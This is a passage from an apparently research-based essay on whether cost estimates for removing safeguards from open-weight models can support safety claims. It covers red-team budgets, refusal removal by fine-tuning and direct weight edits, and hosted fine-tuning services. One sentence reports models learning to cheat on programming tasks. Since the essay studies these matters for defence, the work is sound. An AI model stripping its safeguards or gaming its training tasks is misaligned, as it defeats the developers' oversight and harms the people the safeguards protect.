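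No such calculation supports the deliberate claim, because attackers choose their methods, so the developer has to rely on the testers' skill and motivation. Clymer and colleagues suggest hiring people with a record of evading safeguards, paying them large sums for success, and giving them no shares in the company. Each team gets $42,000 because of the lifetime formula. If the cost of attacks falls by a factor of 4.2 a year, an attack that costs $42,000 today will cost $10,000 in a year, when the claim expires.

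The teams would also have to try every method, including direct edits, prompts and rewriting the weights before training. Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 in credits on its fine-tuning service for research on open-weight safety (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*), about one such team's computing budget.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) shows why the success criterion includes the quality of ordinary answers. The researchers removed safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 405 billion weights. They tested deliberate modification with 51 harmful examples and accidental modification with 50 or 1,000 harmless ones. Most of the original Llama models complied with under 5% of dangerous requests, while altered versions complied with up to 95%.

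Scores on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology hardly changed. But fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Directly editing out the refusals caused almost no loss. A developer who tested only fine-tuning might conclude that an attacker has to accept a worse model, even though direct editing is simpler and avoids nearly all of that loss.

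Nobody could honestly make the table's deliberate claim about refusals today. Cheap direct edits worked on all five defended models that Kuo and colleagues tested, so the claim's budget would have to drop from $10,000 to a few dollars at most. The accidental claim is more realistic, but ordinary safety training may not be enough to support it either. In a 2023 test, Llama-2-7b-Chat gave the most harmful kind of answer to 16.1% of requests after fine-tuning on the harmless Alpaca data.

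### Where a cost claim is useful

For public weights, any business that wants to adapt the model can use the accidental claim to learn which kinds of fine-tuning the developer has tested and when to run its own safety tests. The deliberate claim has to cover the best-funded modifier who would share the result. If that claim fails, the developer can't withdraw the model, so the reopening events matter mainly for decisions about the next release.

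Someone who can steal weights from a leading AI company probably has far more than $10,000 to spend on modifying them. However, the thief may keep the model private, in which case other attackers can't use the altered copy. The design of the defense may also still be secret, which adds points for difficulty in the Common Criteria scoring of attack potential. But the developer probably has copies of the model from before it added the safeguard, and the cost bound doesn't apply if the thief takes one of those.

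A cost claim fits best where customers fine-tune a model through a provider and never receive the weights. Thinking Machines describes this as a stage between ordinary online access and open weights. It says the provider can watch how customers use the model, keep its safeguards in place and revoke access. A provider can also limit the number and size of the updates, so a mathematical certificate that assumes small updates could apply. The advantage is smaller without such limits, and the company's service, Tinker, lets customers choose their data and write their own training procedure. Inspecting the data is not enough, since OpenAI's checks stopped none of the attacks in the 2023 experiments by Qi, Zeng and colleagues. The provider should also test each altered model before customers can use it.

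Clymer and colleagues' method applies fairly well to this setting. A red team can measure how long it takes to get a harmful model past the provider's checks, and the provider can respond when someone finds a faster way.

The developer's own later training can also change a disposition. Training for another purpose may unintentionally reward bad behavior, as when models learned to cheat on programming tasks in the experiments by Khursheed and colleagues. If a disposition reliably survives 100 training steps of a certain kind, the developer can use that number to decide how often to test. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again after any material change to the training data, training method, model design or tools. The developer may also need to correct the model later, which a strong defense could make harder, so it makes sense to keep a copy without the defense in secure storage.

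### The case for using a bound as one layer

Several safeguards can together cost more to defeat than any one of them. If an attacker has to remove refusals and also restore filtered knowledge, the total cost is

*C* = *C*_refusals + *C*_knowledge.

When an attacker must defeat every safeguard, the costs add up, unlike the case of alternative routes, where only the cheapest matters. If removing refusals costs $5 and restoring the knowledge costs $10,000, the attacker needs $10,005. The refusals add almost nothing to the total, but they may still stop people who would never look for an altered copy or learn how to make one.

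However, if the expensive layer removes little knowledge, an attacker has little to restore. When OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining data, the model's biology scores stayed in line with those of o4-mini, which had no such reduction.

A bound can also give defenders time to prepare. Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages so that defenders can find and fix weaknesses before everyone has the weights. If a safeguard holds for even six months after release, software companies may be able to repair flaws that the model could otherwise help attackers exploit. For this purpose the bound doesn't have to last for the life of the model, but the developer needs to know which defenses will be ready when it fails.

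### The case that it gives false assurance

The strongest reason for caution is that a cost figure can change a release decision. A company that would otherwise withhold a dangerous model might release it after reading that misuse costs at least $1 million. If the figure is wrong, the company can't take the model back. TAR's claim to resist thousands of updates lasted about four months, but it was an academic experiment and no important release depended on it.

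A precise figure can also hide how little the testers tried. "Over $14,200" partly reflects the number of combinations that FAR.AI tested, although it sounds like a property of a model. Most readers of a safety case will remember the amount and forget the assumptions. Developers also benefit from a high figure, and the easiest way to get one is to test attacks that are unlikely to work.

One way to test how much a safety argument depends on a cost bound is to set the cost to zero and see whether the conclusion still holds. OpenAI's argument for gpt-oss passes this test for refusals, because its researchers removed them before measuring anything else. The framework's green zone also passes. An argument that a highly capable model is safe because its refusals are expensive to remove would fail.

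As models improve, developers will find it harder to avoid relying on a cost bound. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach High capability, and they name tamper resistance and stronger defenses in society as possible responses. A developer of such a model could no longer argue that an altered copy would be too weak to matter. If it still wanted to publish the weights, its safety argument would have to rely much more on a cost bound than the arguments for gpt-oss or Inkling did.
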